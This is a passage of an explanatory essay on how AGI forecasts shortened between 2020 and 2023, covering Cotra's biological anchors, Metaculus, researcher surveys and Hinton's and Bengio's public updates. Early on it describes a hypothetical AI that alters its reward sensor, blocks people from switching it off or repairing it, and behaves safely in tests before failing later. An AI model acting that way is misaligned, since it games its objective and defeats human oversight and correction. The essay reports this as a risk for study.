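# How shortening AGI timelines undercut the "long-term" label for catastrophic AI risk, 2020–2023

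## What "long-term" AI risk meant before 2020

In the 2010s, researchers used "long-term AI risk" to mean the dangers of artificial intelligence far more capable than anything that then existed, above all the danger that such systems would escape human control and kill or disempower humanity. "Near-term AI risk" meant the harm that existing systems were already doing or would soon do. Between 2020 and 2023, many forecasters came to expect the more capable systems much sooner, and many of the people who feared those systems stopped calling the risk long-term. Critics distrusted both the forecasts and the change of wording.

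### The division of labour

The two labels referred to fields of work as much as to spans of time. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) reviewed how scholars used them, and its near-term examples included data privacy, algorithmic bias, accidents with self-driving cars and the ethics of autonomous weapons. These were concrete problems that people already understood fairly well, and most came directly from recent progress in machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) discusses a case that Kate Crawford of Microsoft raised in 2016, in which racial bias in software for assessing criminals in the United States led to harsher prison sentences for African-Americans than for Americans of European descent. Journalists had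 investigated the software, and the people it harmed were already in prison.

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), described a typical long-term problem, by contrast, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The AI company DeepMind had built a program that learned to play Atari games by choosing moves that raised the score, which served as its reward. A much better learner acting in the real world could take a shortcut by altering the sensor that reports the reward so that it always showed the maximum, and then keeping people from switching the system off or repairing it. Formally, this would be a correct solution to the task the designers had set. Because only a sophisticated system could find the shortcut, the system might look safe in every test and go wrong later, when more was at stake. Nobody in 2016 had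 such a system, so the research was preparation for one.

Two terms for such future systems recur throughout the debate. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ, so a forecast means little unless readers know which one it uses. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, preferred the second term because it doesn't specify how the change happens. A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enough to count as transformative, even if it lacked many abilities that every human has.

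### Why such AI seemed far away

The field's founders, including Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good, expected human-level AI soon. In 1965 Good warned of machines that would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. According to Baum, most researchers turned to narrow systems built for particular tasks after these predictions failed, and some avoided general intelligence for fear of losing their respectability. Discussion of AGI revived in the 2010s, partly because machine learning had begun to work much better and partly because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). By then, a generation of researchers had learned to think of human-level AI as far off, if it ever came.

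Survey forecasts from before 2020 put human-level AI decades away. A *timeline* is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, usually expressed as a probability distribution over years. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 352 who replied gave this, in aggregate, a 50% chance of happening within 45 years. Respondents to a late 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), put the 50% mark for human-level machine intelligence at 2060.

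These estimates were rough. When Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents a logically similar question, about machines able to carry out every occupation, the 50% date moved from 45 years away to 122. Karnofsky suspected that many experts who took such surveys were answering off the cuff. The aggregate 45-year forecast also gave a 10% chance within nine years. "Decades away" describes the middle of what people believed, and a fair number of them allowed for something much sooner.

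Those who thought the risk not worth discussing placed it even further off. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, compared it to overpopulation on Mars and spoke of it as hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away. But most people who took the risk seriously did not claim that it was close. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, but his companion post on potential risks said it was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away". He called a 20-year window urgent by the standards of philanthropy, where a funder may need that long to help a new field of research develop. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who works mainly on AI safety, recalls that timelines still tended to be decades long in 2020 and even 2021 (Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*).

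### Why the far future entered the argument

The "long-term" label fit catastrophic AI risk both because the risk seemed far off and because the best-known reasons for caring about it concerned people who might live long after anyone now alive.

An *existential risk* is a risk of destroying humanity's long-run potential. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, names extinction as the most obvious way this could happen, and adds a collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a dystopia with no way out. Permanent disempowerment by machines would also count. *Extinction risk* is narrower and covers only the risk that everyone dies. A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of mass death on a world scale, whether or not humanity recovers afterwards. The philosophers discussed here give great weight to recovery. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire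 lasting a decade, as "endurable" disasters, but said explicitly that this did not make them acceptable.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) used a calculation to explain why it matters so much whether humanity recovers. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the Milky Way's supercluster, with some ten trillion stars, could hold about a hundred billion trillion people at a time. Every second of delay in settling it would then lose more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should still put safety before almost everything else, including faster technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone could cause or prevent last for years or decades, so losing the whole future is far worse than starting on it late. He estimated that cutting existential risk by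 a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

*On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013) generalised this reasoning. It argues that because humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. Some things people could do now would change the course of that future by a "not-ridiculously-small" amount, so what matters most, in expectation, is changing it for the better. Beckstead grants that each step needs defending, and philosophers have attacked all of them. The outline does not mention AI or give a date. AI becomes relevant only if one also believes that it is among the few things that can change the course of civilisation. Baum observes that for someone who reasons this way, AI deserves attention even if the chance is small and the machines are centuries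 off.

This outlook later became known as *longtermism*. In a comment under the 2022 forum post *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, the philosopher William MacAskill defined it as the view that people today should treat the protection of future generations as "a key moral priority of our time". *Strong longtermism* makes it "the key moral priority". The difference is large, but not every writer observes it. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) uses "longtermism" for something close to the strong view. It defines the "far future" as beginning more than 1,000 years from now, but the argument could apply to AGI even if forecasts put its arrival much sooner.

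Many people reject the premise that possible people count in this way. A *person-affecting view*, in the form most relevant to AI risk, counts only effects on people who already exist. On this view, extinction would be terrible only because it would cut short the lives of everyone now alive. Bostrom estimated that loss at about 40 years per person, assuming that nobody now alive would live to benefit from the resources of space. He concluded that preventing extinction would be very important but would not override every other concern.

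The phrase "long-term risk" had two meanings. In the temporal sense, a risk is long-term if people expect the event far in the future. In the moral sense, a risk is long-term if the event matters largely because of its effects on the far future, whenever it happens. A risk can be long-term in the moral sense but not the temporal one. Ord opens his book with 27 October 1962, when the captain of a Soviet submarine, under depth charges from American warships, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and one other officer aboard refused his consent. The war could have started that afternoon, but Ord tells the story because centuries of humanity's future might have been lost as a result. Before 2020, AI risk seemed long-term in both senses, so most people had little reason to say which one they meant.

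### Who took part

Three groups appear throughout the dispute. *Safety advocates* are researchers and campaigners who work to keep advanced AI under human control. *Longtermist philosophers and funders* supplied much of the moral argument and early money. Many of them belonged to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Ord, who helped start the movement, had come to existential risk from work on global poverty. *AI ethics researchers*, at places such as the AI Now Institute in New York, study the harm that present systems do.

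Before 2020, safety advocates and longtermists overlapped so heavily that outsiders could easily mistake them for one group. *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser 2013) is an interview conducted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. At the time, Beckstead sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism and had just joined Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Karnofsky's closest technical advisers on AI were friends from the same movement, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Still, a safety advocate did not have to be a longtermist. Prunkl and Whittlestone found that people who prioritised advanced AI disagreed substantially about why its risks mattered most. Some of the scientists Baum counts among the "futurists" cared about AGI mainly because they wanted to build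 it.

Relations with the ethics researchers were often poor. In the *New York Times* in 2016, Crawford called the warnings of Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". To longtermists, present harms could look trivial next to the loss of the entire future. Baum found this ironic because both camps appealed to equality. Crawford objected to software that treated black and white defendants unequally, while the longtermists held that a life in the distant future counts for as much as one today, which led them to pay less attention to such cases.

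In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the divide between the two a mistake, because research directions, policies and collaborations set up for today's problems could shape how later ones turned out. They also thought people working on present harms could use the long-term camp's forecasting. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) objected that the two labels lumped together several different things, and said most of their own work, on the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI, fit neither. Despite such objections, AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated systems, still put AGI and superintelligence under the "long-term" heading in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025).

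## How forecasts of advanced AI moved between 2020 and 2023

Before 2020, surveys of AI researchers put human-level AI around 2060. By the end of 2023, several of the best-known forecasts had moved earlier by ten years or more. They moved at different times and for different reasons. One popular forecast moved later for a year before it moved earlier, and a group of forecasters with proven records still thought AGI by 2030 was very unlikely.

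### The scaling law and GPT-3

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Researchers score it by its *loss*, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published a formula for how the loss falls as models grow. The team, mostly at the AI company OpenAI, trained networks of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). With enough training text, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N like this:

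L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant fitted to the data. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which lowers it by about 5%.

Similar formulas held for the amount of training text and for *compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The exponent for compute is only 0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The regularity of the curves impressed forecasters. The curves ran smoothly over more than six orders of magnitude, and design details such as the network's depth or width made little difference. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually, because the loss has to level off before it reaches zero, but they saw no sign of this yet. Nobody had a settled explanation for the pattern, so anyone who extended the curves was extrapolating a trend they couldn't fully explain.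 *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason as unclear.

A lower loss also doesn't necessarily give a model useful abilities. The evidence connecting the two came in May 2020, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3. The model had almost the same design as GPT-2 from the year before but over a hundred times as many parameters, 175 billion in total. Its loss stayed close to the predicted curve for another two orders of magnitude of compute.

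GPT-3's surprising ability was *few-shot learning*. Until then, engineers who wanted a language model to do a new task usually trained it further on thousands of labelled examples, which changed its parameters. With GPT-3, a user could type a few worked examples, such as English sentences each followed by a French translation, and then a new English sentence. The model would continue the pattern by translating it, with no change to its parameters. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) says that GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability.

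One test was to supply the last word of a passage, using the context of the whole paragraph. A recent doubling of model size had improved the best score by only 1.5%, and some researchers had concluded that further scaling was "not the path forward". Given examples of the format, GPT-3 got 86.4% right, over 18 points above the previous record. The smallest model in the series did worse with the examples than without them. Part of the test had leaked into GPT-3's training text, though Brown and colleagues judged the effect negligible. GPT-3 still did badly on some other tests, including several of reading comprehension.

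*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports on a workshop about GPT-3. Participants found it remarkable that the model's abilities came merely from scale, and several expected improvement to continue with much larger models.

This changed the kind of question forecasters had to answer. If human-level AI depends mainly on compute, they can estimate how much is enough, what it will cost and when somebody will be able to pay for it, whereas if it depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, they can only guess when someone will have them. GPT-3 made the assumption that compute was sufficient plausible enough to build a forecast on, although it did not show that the assumption was true, and the loss curve did not indicate which abilities would appear at which point.

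### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, built the most detailed forecast of this kind. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she estimated when training a transformative AI system would become affordable. She began with the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence, and asked how much compute it would take to train a comparable system using 2020 methods.

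She estimated that a transformative model would need about 10¹⁶ operations for every second's worth of human thinking. This is ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for artificial designs being less efficient. From the ratio of operations to parameters in existing networks, she inferred that such a model would have roughly 300 trillion parameters. Training it would then take

training compute = F × H × (K × P^α)

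where F is the operations per second of thinking, P is the number of parameters, and the part in brackets is the number of examples the model must learn from. Cotra took K and α from research on how the need for data grows with model size.

The remaining term, H, is the *effective horizon*, which is roughly how long the model must work before anyone can tell how well it did. This takes about a second for predicting text and might take years for running a research project. Cotra considered values from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Because the whole estimate is multiplied by H, the two ends of that range give results that differ by a factor of a billion.

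She combined this calculation with others. In its summary *grokking bioanchors*, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, lists six ways she connected the brain to training compute and the weight she gave each.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much compute as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
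| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like model, horizon of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-like model, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-like model, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
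| Evolution | Training takes as much compute as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covered the possibility that all six were far too low. Even the short-horizon estimate is 40 million times the roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations that Google used to train its language model PaLM in 2022.

The other half of the forecast concerned money, because the forecast date is when the largest training budget would cover the cost of the compute needed. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that after 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky estimated that training a brain-sized model on the hardest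 tasks would have cost around a million trillion dollars at the time, far more than all the wealth in the world.

At these rates, the compute that a leading developer can effectively buy grows about 8,000-fold in a decade. As long as the trends last, a thousandfold error in Cotra's estimate for the brain would move the date by only about eight years. The billionfold range in the horizon matters more because it corresponds to over twenty years.

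Combining all the anchors gave about an 8% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Her figure for 2036 was about 15%.

The main objection was that compute might not be the bottleneck. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 review of AI forecasts, Alexander compares the problem to flight, which the Wright brothers could not achieve just by building something with a bird's wingspan. They had to understand the principles of flight. He found Cotra's replies convincing. Karnofsky saw a more practical difficulty, that it may be prohibitively hard to arrange for the system to practise a task such as scientific research a huge number of times.

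He still thought the forecast was more likely to be too late than too early. Even if new ideas were needed, researchers would have decades and growing funding to find them. Some reviewers also thought a model could learn long tasks by mastering short pieces of them, which would make it unnecessary to train on the longer horizons that need more compute. According to Epoch AI, Cotra thought her method overstated the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, because regulation and other obstacles could delay it, and understated the chance late in the century, because researchers would probably have found other ways to build it by then.

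### Why Cotra shortened her forecast

In August 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* shortened her forecast for transformative AI. She now put the chance at about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% in her earlier forecast) and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. "Long-term" was still a fair description of a median 18 years away, but a poor one of a 15% chance within eight years.

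Her main reason was that she had come to think transformative AI required less. In 2020 she had imagined a system that could do nearly all the work of a remote employee, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the resulting systems would soon automate everything else. If AI that writes and tests machine learning code made the field ten times faster, the last ten years of work toward an AI scientist would take one. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them. And since code gives quick feedback, she put more weight on short horizons.

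Other reasons came from events. Deep learning had gone two years without stalling, and progress on some benchmarks had been notably faster than forecasters had predicted. She had also underestimated by a factor of almost ten how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. She now expected profitable AI products to attract investment that would speed up progress further.

One finding from 2022 seemed to support longer timelines. Ajeya Cotra had assumed, based largely on Kaplan's work, that the data a model needs grows as the 0.8 power of its size. A team led by Hoffmann found that data should grow in direct proportion to size, which makes a brain-sized model more expensive to train. A reader commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* objected that learning to train models more efficiently could hardly make AI arrive later. The finding raises the cost of training transformative AI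 if that requires a model of a given size, but lowers the cost if it requires a given loss.

Alexander attributed only about one and a half of Cotra's four main reasons for the ten-year shift to GPT models being more impressive than expected. The rest were a lower bar and corrected inputs, so the shift was only partly a response to what AI systems had done since 2020. Cotra also acknowledged social pressure. Most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long, though most economists and machine learning researchers would probably have said they were too short. A later retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits her with foreseeing the AI boom but says that AGI in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible".

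### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. It combines them into a community prediction that gives more weight to people who have been right before. Its two best-known AI questions ask when a developer will announce a "weak" general AI and when one will announce a stronger kind.

The weak version requires a single system to pass a Turing test (convincing a judge in conversation that it is human), interpret ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system must also be able to explain its choices. The stronger version requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judge tries to expose it, answer expert questions in many fields, pass programming interviews and assemble a kit from instructions.

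Even the stronger list falls short of AGI as most people mean it. A system could pass every test without being able to run a company, do original science or hold down an ordinary office job for a month. By 2022, separate programs could almost do each task on the weak list, and the remaining difficulty was getting one system to do them all.

The forecast on the weak question was about 2050 in early 2020 and fell to around 2032 after GPT-3. Over the following year it gradually rose again, reaching about 2047 in October 2021. In spring 2022 it dropped from 2042 to 2036 within days, and by 31 October it was 2028.

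Alexander found that most commenters on the site attributed the sharp drop to PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022. PaLM contained no new principle, but it was larger than GPT-3 and performed better, as the scaling laws implied it would. One forecaster wrote that the results were predictable but still removed uncertainty. In May, DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm.

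That explanation is incomplete, because nobody has given a good reason for the earlier rise. In the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023), one reader pointed out that the forecast had drifted later in 2021 while research was steadily confirming that scaling worked. Another thought the data were too noisy to date the turning point. In the month of the sharp drop, the number of people forecasting on the weak AGI question also grew by about a quarter, so some of the drop may have come from new forecasters rather than from existing ones changing their minds.

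Most of the shortening on both Metaculus questions came before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so public excitement about ChatGPT cannot account for it. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports a spring 2023 forecast of January 2026 for the weak question, only about two years earlier than before ChatGPT. The forecast for the stronger question moved further, from 2040 to October 2031, but it had already fallen from mid-2057 to 2040 in the months before the release.

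These dates may not be reliable. Alexander observes that if the 2023 estimate was right, the estimate from three years earlier was off by 25 years. The forecasts were also inconsistent. In spring 2023, the dates forecast for the two questions were almost six years apart, but on a third question the same community expected superintelligence, a far higher bar, only about three and a half years after weak general AI.

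### The slower forecasts

Machine learning researchers were slower to change their forecasts. In 2022, Katja Grace's team repeated its 2016 survey with the same questions. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2059, or by 2060 after a small correction to the data. That was only one or two years earlier than the 2016 survey's date of 2061, despite GPT-3 and the developments that followed it.

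*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and after Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most senior figures, had publicly shortened their own forecasts. The 50% point was now 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027. The new survey covered researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but this seems to have had little effect on the answers.

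The wording of the question had a very large effect on the forecasts. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached, and the others estimated its probability by fixed dates. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. As in 2016, respondents also expected the automation of every occupation much later than that of every task, this time in 2116. The shortening is more reliable than any single date, because even the 34-year answer was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022, and the date for all occupations also moved earlier, from 2164.

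The 2022 responses on specific milestones give another reason to doubt that the survey answers rest on much analysis. Alexander found that ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the survey, met five milestones that the researchers had placed four to ten years away. They also expected AI to master professional poker in 2027, although a program had beaten top players in 2019. In both 2016 and 2022, they tended to put tasks of similar apparent difficulty a similar number of years ahead. If researchers answer this way, the 2060 date and the later drop to 2047 are both weak evidence of when AGI will arrive.

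For the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on AI and other large-scale risks. They worked in teams for several months, wrote out their reasoning, and could win prizes for good arguments. One question was when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, which avoided the need for a separate definition of AGI. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, about 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The median expert gave it 3%, 46% and 85%.

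The superforecasters knew about the scaling laws. Those who expected AGI later argued that the laws might stop holding, that training data could run out, that the last part of the problem might be the hardest, and that governments might slow development on purpose. They also pointed to the poor record of past predictions about advanced AI.

Differing definitions cannot explain all of the disagreement between Metaculus and the superforecasters. The tournament also had a question about "advanced AI", meaning one system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. These requirements are harder than Metaculus's weak list and easier than its strong one. On 31 October 2022, the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus forecasts were 2028 for the weak list and 2040 for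 the strong one. If the two groups had agreed, the superforecasters' median would have fallen between those dates, but it was 2060.

It is unclear which group deserved more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-term political and economic questions, and nobody has tested them on technology decades ahead. Their answers also changed with the question. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, this time defined as AI that can cheaply replace all human labour or change the world just as deeply. Not all skilled forecasters agreed with them. In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, defined by a demanding Turing test.

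By 2023, serious people disagreed about whether advanced AI was probably decades away. Someone who accepted the superforecasters' estimates could still call AI risk "long-term" in the temporal sense, but someone who accepted Metaculus's could not.

### The forecasts side by side

The milestones differ, so these medians are not rival answers to a single question. Only rows with the same milestone show a forecast moving.

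| Forecast | Date made | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey, Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| Biological anchors, Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050 |
| Metaculus, weak question | Late 2020 | One system passes a short list of tests | About 2032 |
| Metaculus, weak question | October 2021 | Same | About 2047 |
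| Researcher survey | 2022 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2059 (later corrected to 2060) |
| Personal update, Cotra | August 2022 | Transformative AI | About 2040 |
| Metaculus, weak question | 31 October 2022 | One system passes a short list of tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, strong question | 31 October 2022 | One system passes a harder list, including robotics | 2040 |
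| Tournament superforecasters, Hadshar | 31 October 2022 | "Advanced AI": one system passes four tests | 2060 |
| Tournament superforecasters, Hadshar | 31 October 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Between 2050 and 2100 |
| Metaculus, weak question, The Decoder | Spring 2023 | One system passes a short list of tests | January 2026 |
| Metaculus, strong question, The Decoder | Spring 2023 | One system passes a harder list, including robotics | October 2031 |
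| Researcher survey, Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Researcher survey, Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |

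## Senior researchers who shortened their forecasts in public

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning, the method behind GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In the first half of 2023, Hinton and Bengio said publicly that they had overestimated how far away human-level AI was. They now thought it might arrive within a few years, and that people might lose control of it. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, didn't share their alarm.

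### Hinton

Hinton had worked on neural networks for fifty years, the last ten at Google. In March 2023 he told CBS News that he used to expect "general purpose AI" in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 years or less, according to the University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* (2023). At the start of May he left Google, partly to speak freely. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", as quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*. By 27 May his estimate was "maybe only five years", as he told Allyn (2023) in an interview for American public radio.

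These remarks are hard to turn into a forecast. Hinton's old estimate starts at 20 years in one interview and 30 in another, his new one is between 5 and 20, and the milestone changes from general-purpose AI to AI more intelligent than a person. He attached no probabilities. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* reports that two years later his range was 4 to 19 years, with "a good chance" of 10 years or less. Taking two years off 5 to 20 gives 3 to 18, so his forecast had hardly moved since the large change in early 2023.

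Hinton gave Allyn two reasons for shortening his forecast. The first was that a chatbot he was testing at Google seemed to understand a joke he told it, which unsettled him and made him realise that AI able to outperform people was much closer than he had thought. The second had come to him over February, in what he described to Time as a "slow eureka moment". He had always assumed that the brain worked better than artificial networks, so making the networks more like brains would improve them. Now he suspected that the digital networks already learned in a better way and were just smaller than brains.

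He explained why in a lecture at Cambridge on 25 May, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) summarises. A neural network holds what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. On digital hardware, any machine that loads the same weights will do exactly the same computation. A developer can therefore run many copies of one network and give each copy different data. Each copy works out how its weights should change to do better on the data it has seen. The machines then average the changes and apply the result to all the copies:

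new weights = old weights + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Here n is the number of copies and Δ₁ is the change the first copy computed. After this step, every copy has been updated using all the data, although each processed only its own share.

People can't do this, because one person's connection strengths suit that person's neurons and would be useless in another brain. Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal" because the knowledge dies with the hardware. A teacher can only produce words and actions for a pupil to imitate. Hinton told a conference in May that explaining quantum mechanics to someone is "a long, painful process", the journalist Sara Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Bengio gives the rate of speech as about 39 bits a second. At that rate, reading out one set of weight changes for a network the size of GPT-3, at 16 bits per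 weight, would take more than two thousand years.

Hinton also thought that backpropagation, the procedure digital networks use to learn, scales better than any known equivalent for brain-like hardware. As evidence, he pointed out that models such as GPT-4 have far fewer connections than a brain but know perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person. Time reported that if companies kept enlarging their models at the same rate, a network might have 100 trillion connections, about as many as a brain, in less than five years.

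The argument gives good reason to think that digital systems can eventually overtake people. It is weaker support for any particular date, which also depends on the assumption that size is most of what's missing. Cotra's 2020 model already assumed a network with about 300 trillion parameters, and her date was decades away because of the cost of training such a network on long tasks. The fact that a chatbot knows more than any person is also weaker evidence of better learning than it looks. By Bengio's estimate, a person would need tens of thousands of lifetimes to read a chatbot's training text, and children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that amount.

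### Bengio

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, told a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that he had shortened his estimate for human-level AI, by which he meant systems at least comparable to people on most cognitive tasks. He had previously thought it would take between a few decades and a century, and now thought it would take between a few years and a couple of decades. The short end worried him most, because scientists and governments would probably need more than five years to prepare (Bengio (2023), *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). In an essay published after the hearing, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he gave a range of 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence.

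That bold forecast implies about a 90% chance by 2043. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed that autumn gave a 50% chance by 2047, but for a harder milestone, machines beating people at every task.

Bengio's essay explains why he shortened his forecast. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, which reassured him that it was still poor at deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes. Then GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. Bengio had spent years trying to build reasoning into neural networks, assuming this needed new ideas. He still believed something was missing, but he had been working for over two years on a method that might supply it, and he began to think the gap could close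 soon. Outsiders can't easily weigh this last reason because it rests on his hopes for his own unfinished research.

Bengio had known the argument for catastrophic risk since about 2019, when he read a draft of *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. He followed Russell's reasoning about machines whose goals differ from ours, but thought it would matter only "in a distant future". He and his colleagues also expected human-level AI to be so unlike existing systems that nobody could yet design safety measures for it. By 2023 both reasons for waiting had weakened. Bengio had set the risk aside because he thought it was long-term in the temporal sense, and he took it up when he stopped believing that, not because he had adopted a new view about the value of future people.

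Bengio wrote that cognitive biases were probably still affecting his judgment and that no mathematical model could settle the matter. His forecast and Hinton's are also not independent evidence, because both men were reacting to the same few chatbots within months of each other, and Bengio's essay relies on Hinton's account of digital hardware to explain why human-level systems would soon become superhuman.

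### Why their warnings carried weight

The Associated Press article *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023) listed Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger among the people already warning about AI, but said insiders were attracting particular attention. On LessWrong, a forum popular with safety advocates, a commenter under *Geoff Hinton quits Google* wrote that Hinton was suddenly "the most high profile and credible public voice on AI risk" and urged the community to coordinate its message with his.

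Effective altruists had published much more careful forecasts than Hinton and Bengio, but sceptics could more easily dismiss the effective altruists as people who had never built such systems and had believed in the danger before there was much evidence of it. If anything, Hinton and Bengio had reason to resist the conclusion, since it meant that their life's work might do great harm. Bengio wrote that this was painful to face, and that some days he wished he could brush the thought away.

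Hinton and Bengio also made the case without longtermist premises. Hinton, quoted by Fortune (2023), called AI an existential risk and said "it's close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now". At the May conference he said that a takeover would be bad for everyone, so rival countries ought to be able to cooperate against it. Bengio wrote about his 20-month-old grandchild and the many people whose lives AI might damage or destroy. Both also spoke of humanity's future, but neither multiplied a small probability by trillions of possible descendants, an argument that is unnecessary for someone who thinks the danger may be five years away.

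Hinton and Bengio were only partly independent of the safety movement. Bengio read its literature during 2023, and in his testimony he thanked Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, for feedback. Inventing a technology also does not make someone good at predicting its progress, and by their own account both men had been badly wrong about it until a few months earlier.

### The pause letter

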